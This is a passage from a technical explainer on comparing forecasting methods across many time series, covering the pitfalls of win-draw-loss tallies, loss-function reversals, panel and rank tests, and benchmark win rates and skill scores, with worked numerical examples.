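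Suppose two series each have 50 test points, with losses measured in thousands of dollars. On the first, A has a mean gain of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the statistic is 3.5 and A wins. On the second, A has a mean gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 50, so the statistic is 1.4 and the result is a draw, even though the mean gain is 100 times larger.

Counting wins can put the worse method ahead. Suppose A's average loss is 0.1 lower than B's on each of nine series like the first, while B's is 10 lower than A's on a tenth series as volatile as the second. A has nine wins, one draw and no losses, but its total loss per period is 9.1 higher than B's. The evidence from the tenth series is weak, since the mean difference has a standard error of about 7, and the true difference could be zero. Still, a company that pays for all the errors should be more concerned about the tenth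 series than about the other nine.

A method can also lose a win by forecasting better. Suppose a series has 20 test points, and A gains 2 on ten of them and nothing on the other ten. The corrected statistic for one-step forecasts is 4.4, a clear win. If one of the gains were 100 instead of 2, A's mean gain would rise from 1 to 5.9, but the standard deviation would rise much more. The statistic would fall to 1.2, and the tally would count the series as a draw. A draw is reasonable, because most of the mean gain would come from a single observation.

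Some users want steady gains. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* argues that central banks and finance ministries can accept an occasional unusually good forecast but cannot tolerate severe failures. In its pre-pandemic forecasts of US unemployment four quarters ahead, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network had squared errors 20% and 18% lower than a simple autoregression. But the random forest was much safer, with a Sortino ratio (the average gain divided by the typical size of the shortfalls) of 4.8, against 0.5 for the neural network.

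The Diebold-Mariano statistic is a poor guide to this kind of safety, because unusually large gains reduce it just as unusually large losses do. Its adjustment for autocorrelation can also hide a long failure. Suppose A is worse by 0.3 standard deviations on average over 50 test points. The statistic is −2.1, a loss, if the bad periods are scattered, but −1.2, a draw, if they come in long runs that triple the long-run variance. The draw is statistically sound, but a long run of bad forecasts may do a policymaker more harm than the same errors spread over many years.

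### How the choice of loss can reverse a result

The best forecast under squared loss is the mean of the possible values, and the best under absolute loss is the median. Raising a forecast slightly reduces its absolute loss by the same small amount for every value above it and increases the loss by that amount for every value below, so the best forecast has half the values on each side. Under squared loss, the change is roughly proportional to each value's distance from the forecast, so the increases and decreases balance at the mean. The mean and median are equal for symmetric data but can be far apart for skewed data, so two forecasters can give very different forecasts when one is optimal under squared loss and the other under absolute loss.

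Suppose a shop sells no units of a product in 24 of 36 weeks and three units in each of the other 12. Method A always forecasts the median, 0, and method B always forecasts the mean, 1.

| Sales in the week | Weeks | Absolute loss: A | Absolute loss: B | Differential | Squared loss: A | Squared loss: B | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 9 | 4 | −5 |
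| Average | | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

For one-step forecasts, the corrected Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.09 under absolute loss and −2.09 under squared loss. The 5% critical value with 35 degrees of freedom is 2.03, so with the same forecasts, A wins under one loss function and is beaten under the other. Both results are correct if sales continue in this pattern and the weeks are independent. Across a thousand similar products, changing the loss function could turn a large lead in wins into an equally large deficit.

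The shop can't decide what to stock from either result. If the goods spoil after a week, a missed sale costs $9 and an unsold unit costs $1, then stocking A's forecast costs an average of $9.00 a week, stocking B's costs $6.67, and stocking three units every week costs $2.00. The loss that matches these costs penalises forecasting too low nine times as heavily as forecasting too high. The forecast that minimises this loss on average is the 90th percentile of demand, which neither method is designed to predict.

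The choice of loss can also make a comparison unfair. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise researchers who train their own method to minimise absolute loss and its rivals to minimise squared loss, then compare them all by absolute error. The new method may win simply because it was the only one trained to forecast the median.

In *Profit-oriented sales forecasting*, Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2020) ranked 26 techniques on 35 monthly sales series, 20 of them from the Coca-Cola Company, by both absolute percentage error and expected profit. The seasonal naive forecast had a better average rank than a simple neural network on percentage error (12.40 against 12.52) but a worse one on profit (13.14 against 12.59). Their profit formula ignores errors of up to 1%, subtracts 1.5% of profit for each percentage point of larger errors, and slightly favours forecasts that are a little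 too high.

Such reversals are more common near the top of a ranking than across the whole ranking. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests methods for predicting the course of language model training runs, ranked 26 methods in ten settings by mean absolute error and three related measures. The rankings agreed closely, with average Kendall's tau values between 0.89 and 0.97 (1 means identical order), but the top three methods were the same under all four measures in only three settings.

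Some disagreement between measures is noise from having too few series. In Armstrong and Collopy's study, the average correlation between the rankings from different measures was 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with 90. But more series will not remove the disagreement in the shop example, because the two losses there favour different forecasts.

### How the choice of series changes the total

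A win-draw-loss total over a collection gives the most weight to the most common kind of series. Nearly half of M4's series are monthly, so a method that does well on monthly data can have more wins overall even if it does badly on most other frequencies.

The short-horizon results of Li and colleagues show how much the weighting can matter. The table compares their subsampling variant of exponential smoothing with the ordinary version. The last two rows combine the three groups in different ways.

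| Series | Number of series | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, steps 1–3 | 24,959 | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Monthly, steps 1–6 | 50,045 | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| Hourly, steps 1–16 | 414 | 53.4% | 11.8% |
| Total, equal weight for every series | 75,418 | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| Total, equal weight for every group | 75,418 | 24.2% | 11.4% |

The variant has about 9,088 wins and 9,681 losses when every series has equal weight, but more than twice as many wins as losses when every group has equal weight, because the 414 hourly series then supply a third of the total. The tests use a single forecast origin, so the percentages are doubtful, but the same reversal could happen with perfect tests. Neither total suits everyone. For someone who forecasts quarterly sales, the quarterly row alone is more useful than either.

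Even when every series has equal weight, series with longer test periods affect the lead more because their differences are more likely to be significant. The quarterly series make up a third of the collection in the table but only 12% of the wins and losses. Suppose A is better by 0.2 standard deviations on 500 series with 24 test points each, and B is better by the same margin on 500 series with 100 test points each. The methods are evenly matched over the collection, but A's expected tally is about 82 wins and 259 losses.

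Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If A wins on three products and loses on five, B is ahead. But if one of A's three winning products appears as ten series, one for each shop that sells it, A leads by 12 wins to five. A retailer who must forecast for all ten shops may have good reason to count them all, but a researcher asking which method is better in general does not, because the ten series probably rise and fall together. For this reason, *fev-bench* avoids using the same data at several horizons, which would create correlated tasks that add little new information.

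The mix of subjects also varies between benchmarks. Energy data make up 27% of the datasets in *fev-bench* but 8% of those in TIME, another recent benchmark. For data about nature, the shares are 5% and 32%. A method especially good at forecasting electricity demand could therefore lead on *fev-bench* and trail on TIME, even if neither benchmark contains an error.

### When three methods beat one another in a circle

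With three methods, there may be no overall winner. Suppose the order from lowest to highest loss is A, B, C on one series, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three series, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat datasets as voters and models as candidates, so a cycle of majority wins is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. They checked two sets of language model results, one with 22 models on 57 subjects and the other with 4,507 models on 24 tasks. In both, one model beat every other model on a majority of the datasets, so there was no cycle for first place.

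Researchers can avoid cycles by ranking methods on their average win rate, the share of its comparisons with rivals that a method wins. But *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) notes that this rate depends on which models are compared. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on three series and B, C, A on two others. If only A and B are compared, A wins on three series and B on two. With C included, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, because A also loses to C on the two series where it loses to B. Gordienko and colleagues report that the language model benchmark HELM Capabilities used mean scores instead of win rates in 2025, partly because win rates depend on the set of models.

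## What can be reported beside the counts or in their place?

A researcher can combine the loss differentials from the *N* series and run one test or compute one average, instead of sorting *N* test results into wins, draws and losses. This keeps the size of each difference and uses the evidence from series that would otherwise count as draws. These approaches average different quantities, so they can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

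### Testing the average over all series

Economists call a collection of series that cover the same dates a panel. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, extend the Diebold-Mariano test to panels. In a simple version of their model, the loss differential of series *i* at time *t* is

$$d_{it}=\mu_i+\lambda_i f_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is A's true advantage on series *i*, $f_t$ is a shock that affects many series at once, such as a financial crisis, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly series *i* reacts to it, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. A researcher can then test any of three null hypotheses:

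- **Overall:** the average of all the $\mu_i$ is zero.
- **Clustered:** the average of the $\mu_i$ is zero within every one of several groups of series.
- **Joint:** every $\mu_i$ is zero.

Suppose A is better by 0.2 on half the series and worse by 0.2 on the other half. The overall hypothesis is true, so a retailer that must use one method for everything can choose either. The joint hypothesis is false. The clustered hypothesis is false if the groups match the two halves, but true if each group contains an equal mix. In simulations of this kind, the overall test rejected about as often as it would by chance, while the clustered test detected the difference nearly every time in large samples.

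One version of the overall test is easy to compute. At each date, average the loss differentials across the series:

$$\bar d_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_{it}$$

The next step is to run an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test on the *T* averages. A shock that favours A on many series at once moves that date's average, so the estimated variance includes it. Other versions assume that the series are independent, or that their correlation fades with geographic or economic distance. The table shows how often each version of a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis in simulations with 100 series and two common shocks.

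| Correlation the test allows for | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None between series | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Fading with distance | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Any | 8.5% | 4.7% |

Common shocks limit the precision of an average, as they do for a count of wins. If the differentials of 100 equally noisy series have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 46% of the standard error for one series, compared with 10% if they were independent. Adding more series barely helps, so only more dates can make the average much more precise.

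The overall and clustered tests need losses on a common scale, and the clustered test also needs more dates. With ten dates, 100 series and two groups, it rejected a true null hypothesis 14.9% of the time. The joint test needs even more dates because it uses the estimated covariance between every pair of series. Its basic form can't be computed unless there are more test points than series.

Akgun and colleagues applied these tests to forecasts of the next year's economic growth by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The data covered 29 countries over the 19 years from 1998 to 2016. A separate Diebold-Mariano test for each country found a difference at the 10% level in only five, and chance alone would produce about three.

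Across all countries, the OECD's mean absolute error was 0.003 percentage points higher than the IMF's, but its mean squared error was 0.049 lower. Neither difference was close to significant. The IMF did better on both measures for the seven large economies of the G7, and the OECD did better for the other 22 countries. The clustered test did not reject equal accuracy for either group.

Akgun and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the countries into two groups by their loss differentials, and every version of the clustered test rejected equal accuracy. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the test assumes the researcher fixed the groups in advance. Sorting countries by which organisation did better would produce groups with different averages even if every difference were due to chance.

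The growth forecasts also show why the test has to allow for common shocks. For 13 countries, a common component of the absolute errors favoured the OECD in 2008 and the IMF during the recovery, so the 13 results for those years were not independent. In a second study, covering 127 countries, Akgun and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the IMF's inflation forecasts and a forecast of no change were equally accurate on average. The rejection was clearest for the period before the financial crisis.

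A collection with one forecast origin per series is closer to a single cross-section, which has many series but only one time point. The panel tests for independent or weakly correlated series still work there, using the scatter between series to estimate uncertainty. The version that allows for any correlation does not, because estimating how much a common shock varies requires more than one date. The economists Ritong Qu, Allan Timmermann and Yinchu Zhu have developed tests for both panels and single cross-sections. Some of their tests take the common shocks as given and compare the forecasts' accuracy under those shocks.

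### One test on a combined loss

Electricity price forecasters use a similar test. As well as testing each hour separately, Lago and colleagues recommend combining the 24 errors of each day into one loss and running a single test on the daily differentials:

$$d_t=\lVert e_{B,t}\rVert_p-\lVert e_{A,t}\rVert_p,\qquad \lVert e_t\rVert_p=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{24}|e_{t,k}|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $e_{t,k}$ is the error for hour *k* of day *t*, and *p* is 1 or 2. With *p* = 1, the daily loss is the sum of the absolute errors, and the test is the same as the panel test on daily averages. With *p* = 2, the daily loss is the square root of the sum of squared errors, which gives very bad days less weight than squared loss does. Suppose A's daily losses over two days are 3 and 12, and B's are 8 and 8. A has the lower average loss (7.5 against 8) but the higher average sum of squared errors (76.5 against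 64).

The combined test can detect a small advantage that is spread over many hours. Suppose A is better by 0.1 standard deviations in every hour, and the test period is 365 days without autocorrelation. A then has a 48% chance of winning each hourly test at the 5% level, so on average it wins about 11 or 12 of the 24. If the differentials are correlated at 0.4 between hours, the combined test with *p* = 1 has an 83% chance of finding A better.

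Lago and colleagues applied the related Giacomini-White test to the daily sums of their models' absolute errors. An average of four neural networks was significantly more accurate than every other model in all five electricity markets they studied.

Like other pooled tests, the combined test can miss a reversal, and it does not show which hours produced the advantage. Hours with large errors have the most influence unless the researcher gives them less weight. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) discusses weighted sums of this kind for forecasts of whole probability distributions. Ziel and Berk consider equal weights natural when the parts have the same scale, as with forecasts of one series at several horizons. A retailer whose products differ greatly in value might instead weight each product by the cost of an error. Ziel and Berk also point out that a weighted sum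 does not show whether a forecast correctly describes how the parts move together.

### Ranking methods on each series

Rank tests need only one average loss per method on each series, so they work even when every series is short, but they assume that the series are independent. The usual choice for two methods is the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, reported with it, gives the size of a typical difference between the two methods' average losses on a series. This estimate is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself.

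Ebrahim and colleagues averaged each series' errors over up to three forecast origins, then used the Wilcoxon test on 1,000 monthly M4 series. The pretrained model TimesFM-3 had a mean scaled error of 0.914. The table compares it with five other methods, including Theta, the classical method that won the M3 competition.

| Rival | Rival's mean scaled error | Series on which TimesFM-3 was better | Wilcoxon result |
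|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.280 | 80.1% | TimesFM-3 better |
| Theta | 0.970 | 56.8% | TimesFM-3 better |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.951 | 54.1% | TimesFM-3 better |
| ARIMA | 0.923 | 52.6% | No significant difference |
| Average of the last three | 0.907 | 48.5% | No significant difference |

A rank test can disagree with a test of the mean. Ebrahim and colleagues ran 180 simulated comparisons of TimesFM-3 with classical methods, and the Wilcoxon test and a paired *t*-test agreed on 163 of them. The largest group of disagreements came from comparisons with the seasonal naive forecast on simulated demand with many zeros. TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on 64.5% to 72.0% of these series, but the naive forecast failed badly on a minority of them. The naive forecast is therefore better by a count of raw wins, TimesFM-3 is better by the *t*-test, and the Wilcoxon test shows no difference.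 For someone who bears the total loss from the errors, the *t*-test is the relevant test.

The Friedman test compares more than two methods. The researcher ranks all *k* methods on each series, with 1 for the most accurate, and computes each method's mean rank $\bar R_j$. If all the methods were equally good, every mean rank would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The test statistic measures how far they are from it:

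$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

For 22 methods on the official test period of the same M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues report a Friedman statistic of 1,054, which is very strong evidence against equality. But more than half of that value comes from the seasonal naive forecast, whose mean rank was 16.44, compared with 11.5 expected under equality. Including one very weak method can therefore make the Friedman test reject equality even if the other methods are nearly equal.

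A more useful question is which methods are significantly worse than the one with the best mean rank. Forecasters call this multiple comparisons with the best. A common version uses the Nemenyi critical difference,

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where *q* is a tabulated value that grows with the number of methods. With 22 methods and 1,000 series the critical difference is 1.04. The best mean rank was 9.85, for FFORMA, the method that came second in M4. Ten methods, including FFORMA, had mean ranks within 1.04 of it. They were six M4 entries, the classical average from the table above, and the pretrained models TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex.

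Being in this group does not make a method significantly better than those outside it. TimesFM-3, with a mean rank of 10.69, was in the group and ARIMA, with 11.13, was not, but their mean ranks differ by only 0.44. Mean rank and mean error can also order methods differently. The winner of M4 had a worse mean rank than the classical average (10.72 against 10.58) but a lower mean scaled error (0.907 against 0.929).

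The assumption of independence is harder to defend in another of the study's comparisons, which used 101 American economic series over the same 18 months to June 2026. Both rank tests distinguished TimesFM-3 only from the seasonal naive forecast. A few series made TimesFM-3's mean error high, including some on which it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates too far. Several interest rates can fall together for the same reason, so forecast errors like these are not independent.

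### Win rates and skill scores

Benchmarks for pretrained models usually report averages instead of tests on single series. *fev-bench* has 100 tasks, each consisting of a dataset with a fixed horizon and loss. For each task *r*, the benchmark averages a model's error over all the series and forecast origins. Write $E_{rA}$ and $E_{rB}$ for the two errors and *R* for the number of tasks. The pairwise win rate of A against B is

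$$W_{AB}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\mathbf 1(E_{rA}<E_{rB})+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(E_{rA}=E_{rB})\right]$$

where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of raw wins, with an exact tie counting as half a win for each model. The skill score measures the average reduction in error:

$$S_{AB}=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{rA}}{E_{rB}}\right)$$

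The exponential term is the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a skill score of 0.10 means that A's errors are typically 10% lower than B's. To limit the effect of extreme results, the benchmark clips the ratios to between 0.01 and 100. If A halves B's error on one task and doubles it on another, the skill score over the two tasks is zero. That is a sensible summary of relative accuracy, but if B had the same error on both tasks, A's total error would be 25% higher.

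Exact ties are rare in forecasting, but the rules of *fev-bench* create some. If a model was pretrained on a task's data, the benchmark replaces its score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This happened to Moirai-2.0 on 28 tasks, so it ties with Chronos-Bolt on all of them. Those ties contribute 14 percentage points to each model's win rate against the other.

The table shows each model's average win rate against all the others and its skill score relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

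| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Average of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| TFT, a neural network trained for each task | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0.0% |

The statistical average beat its rivals slightly more often than TFT did, but TFT reduced error by more. Average win rates put models in the same order as mean ranks, because a model with mean rank $\bar R$ among *k* models has an average win rate of $(k-\bar R)/(k-1)$. FFORMA's mean rank of 9.85 among 22 methods corresponds to a win rate of about 58%.

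*fev-bench* uses a bootstrap to measure uncertainty. It draws 100 tasks at random with replacement from the original 100, recomputes the win rate and skill score, and repeats this 1,000 times. It reports the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Each draw keeps all the models' errors on a task together, so the models are always compared on the same tasks. A difference is significant if the interval for a pairwise win rate excludes 50% or the interval for a skill score excludes zero.

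This bootstrap resamples tasks rather than dates, so it shows how much the result depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a wider population, and the interval will be too narrow if many of them share a shock. For forecasts of whole distributions, the intervals put Chronos-2 ahead of every other model tested but did not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. The ranking was nearly the same when every subject area had equal weight.

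*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measures for a family of pretrained models that Mistral released in October 2026. The largest model has a skill score of 39.5% on *fev-bench*, against 38.0% for t0-gamma, the best model from another developer in the comparison. Both scores use the same baseline, so we can compare the models directly by dividing their errors relative to it. The ratio is 0.605/0.620, or 0.976, so the Mistral model's typical error is about 2.4% lower.

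The largest Timestral model also won on a majority of tasks against every selected competitor on all four benchmarks in the paper, but Petralia and colleagues describe no intervals for these win rates. A bare majority could be luck, since a model needs about 60 wins out of 100 independent tasks to pass the sign test. The threshold is effectively higher on GIFT-Eval, another of the benchmarks, because its 97 tasks come from only 55 datasets. Consistent majorities against many rivals are still encouraging, though all these comparisons reuse the same Timestral forecasts and test data.

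### A report on one invented collection

Suppose a company forecasts the weekly sales of 12 products one week ahead, for 100 weeks. It divides every loss by B's average loss on the same product, so a relative loss of 0.90 means that A's average loss is 10% lower than B's. Product 12 sells only occasionally, and the company decided before the trial to treat it as a separate group. Assume that each product's loss differentials have no autocorrelation, and that the differentials of any two products in the same week have a correlation of 0.2.

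| Product | A's relative loss | Standard error | Test statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 2.50 | Win |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 2.25 | Win |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1.60 | Draw |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.40 | Draw |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.50 | Draw |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 1.20 | Draw |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.25 | Draw |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Draw |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | Draw |
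| 10 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Draw |
| 11 | 1.02 | 0.04 | −0.50 | Draw |
| 12 | 1.45 | 0.15 | −3.00 | Loss |

The company could summarise these results as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tally at the 5% level | 2 wins, 9 draws, 1 loss |
| Raw wins | 10 of 12, or 83% (95% interval 58% to 100%) |
| Wilcoxon test | A better, p-value about 4% |
| Geometric mean of relative loss | 0.978 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.06) |
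| Median relative loss | 0.945 |
| Overall panel test | Statistic 0.47, not significant |

The methods look nearly even from the tally alone. The raw wins show that A was ahead on eight of the nine drawn products, so its advantage may be widespread. The Wilcoxon test also favors A, but it gives product 12 the highest rank whether A's loss there is 45% or 450% higher than B's. Both results also treat the products as independent, but their differentials are correlated, so the evidence for A is weaker than it looks.

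The mean relative loss accounts for the size of the failure on product 12, which reduces A's average lead to 2.2%. The interval comes from resampling products and is wide because about 35% of the resamples leave out product 12, while about 7% include it three or more times. An average this sensitive to one product should be reported with the effects on individual products. A's loss is 3% to 10% lower on ten products, 2% higher on one and 45% higher on product 12.

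The company can use the overall panel test to decide whether to use one method for everything. Averaging the 12 scaled differentials each week gives a mean advantage for A of 0.013, with a standard error of 0.029. The 95% interval runs from a 4% higher loss under A to a 7% lower loss, so the company has no good evidence for replacing B with A on all its products.

Because the company had set product 12 apart in advance, it can also run the clustered test. On the other 11 products, A's average advantage is 0.055, with a statistic of 2.38, while on product 12 B is clearly better. The combined statistic is 23.6, above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two groups. In this trial, using A for the first 11 products and B for product 12 would have made the average scaled loss 5.1% lower than using B throughout.
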